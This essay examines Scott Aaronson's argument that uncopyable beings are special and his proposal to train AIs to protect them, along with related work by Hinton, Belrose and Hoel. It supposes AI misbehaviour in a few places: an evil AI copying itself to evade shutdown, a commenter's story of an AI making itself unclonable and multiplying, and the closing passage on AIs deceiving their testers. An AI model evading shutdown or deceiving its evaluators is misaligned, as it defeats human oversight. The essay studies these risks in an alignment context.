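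A commenter named Signer asked what "basically the same" meant, given that Aaronson accepts that neurons are the right level for explaining cognition. Aaronson replied that a crude scan of someone's neural connections, or a language model trained on all their emails, could well give you *some* intelligent being. He wanted to know whether it would be the *same* being, so that you could expect to wake up as it after your death. He added that if heat from a lava lamp near your head affected your brain in some unknown way, you would still be the same person after someone took the lamp away.

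Signer objected that if you remain yourself through small changes in your brain, a copy with small errors should also be you. Aaronson answered that an object can be impossible to copy and still survive damage. Suppose nobody today can build a violin that sounds like a Stradivarius. A scratched or dented Stradivarius would still have value. Signer replied that if the scratched violin counts as the same violin, a copy only needs to be accurate to the level of the scratches.

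The violin shows that the two properties can go together, but it helps Aaronson's argument less than it seems to. In his example, violin makers can't reproduce the sound, which is a large-scale property and the one people value. The no-cloning theorem prevents the copying of microscopic quantum details only. If a person can lose those details every day and remain the same person, it is hard to see why a copy would need them. The woman deciding about a job in another city, whose chance of accepting depended on a freebit, might also have decided differently after a bad night's sleep, and nobody would have said that someone else had made the choice.

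Aaronson then shifted the argument to the brain's physical history. Your brain today is in a completely different quantum state from yesterday's, but an unbroken physical process connects the two. No one could have written down, at any point in that process, ordinary data containing everything needed to reconstruct the later state perfectly. Uploading a brain does involve a point where such data exists, and a new physical object begins there. Signer objected that gradual changes can also end in death or in completely different thoughts, and asked what would happen if surgeons split a brain's neurons little by little and repaired each half, so that one continuous process led to two people.

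This is a better defense than the violin, because a person who has become a string of data can be restored any number of times. But it changes the role of quantum physics in the argument. If an unbroken history is what makes you yourself, even a perfect duplicate would lack that history, so you would be unique in that sense whether or not physics allowed duplicates.

### Whether unpredictability is worth wanting

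Araújo's second objection was that he wants his decisions to come from the brain circuitry that defines him, and would like that circuitry to be as deterministic as possible. He wouldn't mind if someone with a detailed enough brain scan could then predict everything he did. Unpredictability also seems trivial to him, since a device that measured unknown quantum states from the cosmic background radiation would have it. Aaronson replied that the kind of free will many people believe in, located in their own bodies, requires unpredictability. Without it, your choices would reside both in you and in any computer that had enough information about you.

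In the terms of the 2013 essay, Araújo is a *strong compatibilist*, who thinks people could have free will even if someone built a prediction machine. Aaronson's view is consistent only with *weak compatibilism*, the belief that free will can exist in a universe governed by impersonal laws. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because both could accept the same facts about the machine.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, made a related point in the comments on Aaronson's blog post *My podcast with Dan Faggella*. She said that she decides what to do based on her memories, her desires and what she knows about the world, and that having these reasons makes her largely predictable. In her view, a being whose choices came from arbitrary quantum information left over from the beginning of the universe would hardly be an agent. Aaronson answered that reasons often support two or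 more options, much as a language model may give each of two possible next words a probability above 30 percent. He argued that you can say afterwards that the choice followed from the person's dispositions, but nobody could have identified the relevant ones beforehand, and deciding may even have created them.

The comparison with language models only partly works, because a model's probabilities are known exactly, whereas a freebit would leave the probabilities of a person's choices unknown. It does show how reasons can influence a choice without determining it. But if freebits only settle choices that are already close, most of what we admire in a person's decisions comes from their reasons, which a good copy would share.

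Kosoy's main objection was that we recognize other people as persons by their behavior, and did so long before anyone had heard of quantum mechanics. She imagined an evil scientist who kidnaps a baby, replaces the unknown quantum states in the baby's brain with states he has prepared and recorded, and returns her. The baby, Alice, grows up to become a computer scientist, marries Bob and has three children. The scientist's records would in principle let him make another Alice. Kosoy asked whether Bob should stop regarding Alice as a person if he found out, and whether she would become one if an explosion destroyed the records.

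In reply, Aaronson said people don't carry such thought experiments far enough. In his example, someone takes you to a warehouse with a thousand identical copies of the person you love, shoots a few of them and offers to print more. You might cry if the last one died, he said, but you would learn to live with the loss of spares. You would also treat the copies differently if you could rewind them to erase their memory of anything bad you had done. He agreed with Kosoy that quantum events in a brain can't by themselves affect anyone's moral status, but said that whether others can copy or rewind you is a fact about how you interact with the world, and such facts can matter.

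The warehouse example explains why copying would change our attitudes, but nobody has copied Alice, and her family would lose her for good if she died. Under the 2013 rule, she still counts as special because there is only one of her, whatever the scientist has in his files. A standard based on what physics permits would deny her that status because she could be copied, even though that possibility makes no difference to her life.

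Kosoy argued similarly in a later comment that if copying matters, it should matter whether someone can do it in practice. Memory loss already rewinds people to some extent, and we don't think less of them for it. She compared Carol, whose memory resets every ten seconds, with David, whose memory resets every ten years. Even if Carol loses some of what makes her special, David surely loses much less, so being special must come in degrees. She added that if Bob loves Alice and she doesn't want him to rewind her, he will respect her wishes. This last point seems right. Aaronson's warehouse shows how such power over people might corrupt us, but that is a poor reason to think they matter less.

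### Two arguments from 2026

Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, goes much further than Aaronson. Belrose, a former researcher on the inner workings of AI models, argues that AIs can never be conscious or have moral status, however intelligent they become, because they are abstract programs that people can copy, reset and repeat endlessly. Belrose contrasts them with living things, which organize themselves and gain and lose experiences irreversibly. Belrose answers the objection that only a being's present abilities should count by arguing that a thing's history often distinguishes it from a fake, as with banknotes and signatures.

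Aaronson tries to avoid questions about consciousness, and his 2013 rule would protect the only copy of an AI. Belrose would give that copy no moral status. But being able to copy a thing doesn't show that it feels nothing. If scientists learned how to copy human brains, nobody would conclude that humans had never been conscious.

Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre (2026) argue against legal personhood for AI in *The Rights Monster*. Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI. They think a being needs a unified, lasting consciousness, capable of joy and suffering, to deserve the rights of a human person. They consider current AI systems unlikely to be conscious, and argue that any consciousness these systems did have would be of the wrong kind, a problem made worse as AIs increasingly operate in swarms. In *Here on the threshold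 of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) also worries that if AIs had the vote, they could multiply through copying until they outnumbered human voters.

Neither Belrose's summary nor the abstract of *The Rights Monster* mentions Aaronson, and the resemblance doesn't show that any of these writers follow him. Hoel's point about voting is the easiest to defend, because it doesn't depend on what makes a being valuable. If a candidate could produce a million AI supporters overnight, elections would stop working even if each copy mattered as much as a human does.

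## The proposal to train AIs to value beings that cannot be copied

A dangerous AI that could copy itself would also be harder to stop, because it could start running on new machines while people were shutting down the old ones. In the 2024 essay, Aaronson reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, suggested a remedy. Companies would build powerful AIs only on noisy analog hardware until researchers learned how to make AI reliably do what people want (the alignment problem). An evil AI would then struggle to copy or improve itself.

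Hinton calls this kind of computing *mortal computation*. An ordinary computer keeps software and hardware separate, so a trained network runs equally well on any suitable machine. An analog device computes with physical quantities such as voltages, and no two devices behave in exactly the same way. A network trained on one device adapts to its quirks, so the same settings might work badly on another. The knowledge disappears when the hardware fails, as *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) explains. An AI of this kind would have to pass on its knowledge by teaching a successor, as people do.

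Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, works poorly on such hardware because it requires exact knowledge of what the network computed on the way to its answer. In November 2022 Hinton proposed an alternative, the forward-forward algorithm, which doesn't require this knowledge. According to *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023), he suggested two main advantages: it was a more plausible model of how the brain learns, and it could use analog hardware that needs very little power. But it is less effective than backpropagation, as *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) points out. Noise can also build up in analog networks and make them less accurate.

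Aaronson expects many people to respond "fat chance" to Hinton's suggestion, since digital AI will probably be far more convenient and powerful, and whoever releases it could make enormous profits. A company that switched to analog hardware would give up the better training method and could no longer serve millions of customers with copies of one model. It would have little reason to switch unless its competitors did too.

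### A commandment for digital AIs

Aaronson suggests that if companies are going to build copyable AIs anyway, they should change what those AIs value. He points out that being special won't protect humans from an AI that doesn't care about their specialness. Developers would therefore give AIs what he calls a new religion, using two existing methods. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like the ones they prefer. The other is the system prompt, which contains instructions the model receives before a conversation begins.

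Under the first commandment, an AI would have to look, wherever it is, for sources of creativity and intelligence that nobody can cleanly copy or back up, because their thinking is tied to noisy analog hardware that will decay. The AI must not destroy or enslave them, or "upgrade" them to digital form against their will. It should let them live in peace and reproduce, give each of them as much autonomy as it can, and do whatever best helps them flourish. It should even serve them, defer to their wishes and let them make decisions whenever possible.

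Aaronson offers the AIs two reasons to value beings that cannot be copied. The first is that these beings get only one chance, which he calls an undoubted empirical fact and not a prejudice in favor of meat. The second concerns the unknown quantum states that may have survived from the Big Bang. He says nobody can prove or refute that these states act like "magical pixie dust" and give humans free will and sentience, but people can refute it for a digital AI, which "seems like a difference" to him.

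Governments would require all AIs to follow this religion, at least until someone solves alignment in another way. Aaronson says he is "not sure" whether the idea helps with alignment. He jokes that he is stuck with the idea because nobody can rewind or clone him to get a different one.

The proposal would cost companies less than Hinton's, because they could keep their hardware and training methods. But it would still be hard to enforce, because anyone who obtained a copy of a model's weights could try to train the religion out of the model, and a government might never find out.

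### Whether the second reason can be refuted

Only part of the pixie dust hypothesis is impossible to refute. It combines a claim about physics with a claim about sentience. The physical claim is that unknown quantum states make a brain impossible to copy or predict. Aaronson has described the freebit picture as falsifiable since 2013, and in the comments on the essay he said that such a hypothesis "can be falsified but never proved by observation". Finding a clean digital abstraction layer in the brain would falsify the physical claim. The other claim is that these states make the brain sentient. No experiment could test that, and even a machine that predicted all of a woman's choices would not show whether she felt anything.

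The hypothesis would fail if the physical claim were false, because states that play no part in how the brain works can't make it sentient. Nobody has refuted the hypothesis yet.

A digital AI has a clean digital layer, so engineers can record the random numbers it used, run it again and get the same output. This shows that its behavior doesn't depend on any special quantum ingredient, but the AI could still be sentient, since sentience might have some other source. An AI could also adopt an opposite belief that is just as hard to test. Mateus Araújo, the physicist who questioned Aaronson about free will, imagined AIs that were "silicon fascists" and would dismiss humans' claims to be conscious as a product of evolution that helped humans survive.

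When Vanessa Kosoy challenged his view later in 2024, Aaronson replied that he would change his speculations without apology if evidence undermined them. He called this vulnerability "not a bug but a feature." That is the right attitude for a scientist, but it is a weakness in a safety rule. An AI that held back from harming people partly because nobody could copy them would lose that reason if it learned to scan brains well enough to copy them. Ben Standeven, another commenter, warned that an ethics based on uncopyability would fail if anyone ever observed a person being duplicated. Krishna, also a commenter, thought that what AIs should do to make a good world shouldn't depend so heavily on an unsettled question about brains.

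The first reason is stronger, because humans get only one chance today, whatever the explanation. But it too would weaken once an AI could make backups of people.

### Which beings would qualify

Standeven also objected that the rule would teach AIs to value bacteria and quantum computers as much as humans. Aaronson replied with his "well-marbled" standard, which requires intelligence as well as uncopyability and so excludes bacteria and any quantum computer that only factors numbers. A commenter called AG pointed out that this standard creates a different risk, because most humans might be left at the mercy of AIs if protection depends on creativity and intelligence. AG thought that merely being human should be enough. The rule doesn't say how much intelligence a being needs, and an AI that required a lot could exclude infants and people with severe dementia.

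Some AIs might also be impossible to copy. Krishna asked about AIs that run on quantum computers and use the qubits in their thinking. Engineers who knew how they had prepared the qubits could prepare an identical set, so the AI wouldn't automatically be unique. It might become unique if it took in unknown quantum states from its surroundings and its thinking came to depend on them.

A commenter named Kifla raised a more ordinary case, in which a future AI might run on cheaper hardware that allows random errors. Preventing such errors makes chips much slower and more expensive, and a neural network can tolerate some of them. Aaronson answered that the AI's status would depend on whether someone could cleanly separate the errors from the computation. An AI might therefore gain or lose its special status depending on how well engineers understood its chips.

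Hinton's analog AIs seem to fit the commandment almost word for word, since their thinking would be tied to noisy hardware that eventually fails. Aaronson appears to accept this, because he told Standeven that an intelligence native to analog hardware seems "hard to back up and therefore unwise to destroy". But Hinton wanted such hardware so that people could contain a dangerous AI. If other companies trained their digital AIs to follow Aaronson's commandment, those AIs would have to protect the dangerous analog AI, defer to its wishes and let it reproduce.

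An AI could also change itself to qualify. A commenter named JaredS imagined a very capable AI that sincerely accepts the religion and realizes that its own mind is predictable and so has little value. It has found that human minds are predictable too. It rebuilds itself in space out of analog optical parts exposed to the cosmic background radiation, and within seconds nobody can clone it. It then makes ten thousand approximate copies of itself, which share its values and care about one another. These are now the beings that matter by the standards of its religion, and many humans on Earth want to shut them down.

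JaredS admitted that this was an argument by science fiction. The story illustrates his general advice to align an AI with what you actually care about, not a stand-in for it. A rule about protecting uncopyable beings protects people only as long as they can't be copied. In his story the AI follows the rule faithfully, so better training wouldn't have prevented the outcome.

People could also lose their protection by choice. The commandment forbids AIs to digitize anyone against their will, but someone might want to be uploaded, perhaps to escape a fatal illness. The emulated brain would be copyable, so the AI would no longer have to protect it. Under Aaronson's 2013 rule, deleting the last copy would still be murder, but the commandment doesn't include that rule. An AI could therefore reduce its duties by persuading people to upload.

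### Safe but not free

Even an AI that protected humans might not leave them free. Aaronson himself worries that AIs might treat us as we have treated orangutans, which we keep alive only in zoos and a few small forests. Araújo found even the optimistic outcome bleak. He thought AIs might tolerate us as pets, either because they found us cute or because we had programmed them to regard humans as sacred.

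The commandment is meant to prevent this by instructing AIs to respect people's autonomy and defer to their wishes. But Aaronson's first reason can work against that instruction. If a mountaineer has only one life, an AI that takes this seriously has a motive to keep her off the mountain, though it might let people with backups climb freely. The words "whenever possible" let the AI judge when to respect her decision, so developers would need to say plainly that her wishes come before her safety.

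People's wishes also conflict. Danylo Yakymenko, another commenter, noted that humans hurt each other all the time, and that an AI told to defer to all of them might conclude that it should never intervene. He asked what such an AI should do if some people attacked others with AI weapons. Aaronson agreed that building an AI to protect us from other AIs looked much harder. He had been assuming that an AI that didn't kill us itself would at least be a step in the right direction.

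### Whether AIs would keep the value

One reader, Seth Finkelstein, was reminded of Isaac Asimov's story "Reason", in which a robot that runs an outpost decides that creatures as fragile as humans could not have made it, and explains away everything they say to the contrary. But it keeps following its programming and doesn't regard them as a threat, and the humans decide that its beliefs don't matter as long as it does its job. Aaronson's proposal, by contrast, relies on AIs behaving well *because* of what they have learned to believe about humans, so he has more to fear if they change their minds.

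A commenter named Tyson doubted that human feedback could instill the religion. He thought that training a system to be coherent while making it hold contradictions might cause unforeseeable breakdowns. He preferred a philosophy that would let an AI trace its answers back to a few simple axioms when repeatedly asked "Why?" Aaronson replied that they didn't really disagree, because by "religion" he meant only a set of ethical axioms.

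In August 2025 Hinton made his own proposal about what AIs should value, which was that technology companies should give their models "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He thinks that trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. His model is a mother and her baby, in which the baby is less intelligent but has a good deal of control over the mother. According to one of his slides, quoted in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, such an AI would want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". He also argues that only AIs like this could protect us from rogue ones.

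A mother's love for her baby doesn't depend on whether the baby can be copied, so no discovery about the brain would undermine Hinton's proposal. It would also give an AI no motive to make itself uncopyable. But it looks worse than Aaronson's for human freedom, since a baby can get its mother to feed it but doesn't decide how the household is run. Both men want to instill a concern for people that current AIs apparently lack. In September 2026 Hinton said of current AIs that "their main concern is not our well-being" but whatever goal someone gives them (quoted in Ma 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

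In October 2026, Hinton questioned whether a protective instinct could last in systems that surpass human abilities and can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. The same doubt applies to a commandment. An AI that already cared about people would have a reason to keep that part of its code, since removing it could endanger them. But this helps only if the AI's concern is real to begin with and survives each round of changes.

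Aaronson's later interview with Dan Faggella, who hosts a podcast on what kind of AI would be a worthy successor to humanity, suggests another reason an AI might behave well. Aaronson writes that he still stands by what he said there, including his view of human specialness. His account of the interview doesn't mention the commandment, but he does say that the Golden Rule may be a moral universal that all thriving civilizations would agree on, as they agree that 5 is prime. If so, an advanced AI might treat people decently without any special religion. Faggella suspects that the Golden Rule is mostly a mammalian idea and wouldn't carry over to minds far beyond ours.

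In the comments on that post, Hyman Rosen predicted that building a moral philosophy into an advanced AI from the top down would fail in "spectacularly hilarious" ways. Aaronson asked whether he had a bottom-up alternative. Rosen said he didn't, because such AIs did not yet exist and nobody knew how they would behave.

In 2023, before he proposed the commandment, Aaronson told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI alignment, that a science needs a clear mathematical theory or data from the world, because you need something outside yourself to show when you are wrong. His 2024 essay offers neither for the commandment and doesn't describe an experiment, but developers could devise one. They could train one copy of a model on the commandment and another on a plain instruction to protect people, then give both the same simulated conflicts. Some conflicts could involve an upload or an analog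 AI, and in others the model could learn that scientists had copied a brain. The developers could then retrain both models for an unrelated task and repeat the test.

A model might still recite the commandment without being guided by it. Filan raised the problem of AIs clever enough to deceive the people testing them, and Aaronson answered that he expected the ability to deceive to develop gradually, starting with clumsy attempts. If he is right, developers should catch some early models that only pretend to hold the value. Aaronson added that if deception instead appeared suddenly and fully formed, he would tend to agree with those who think we are doomed.
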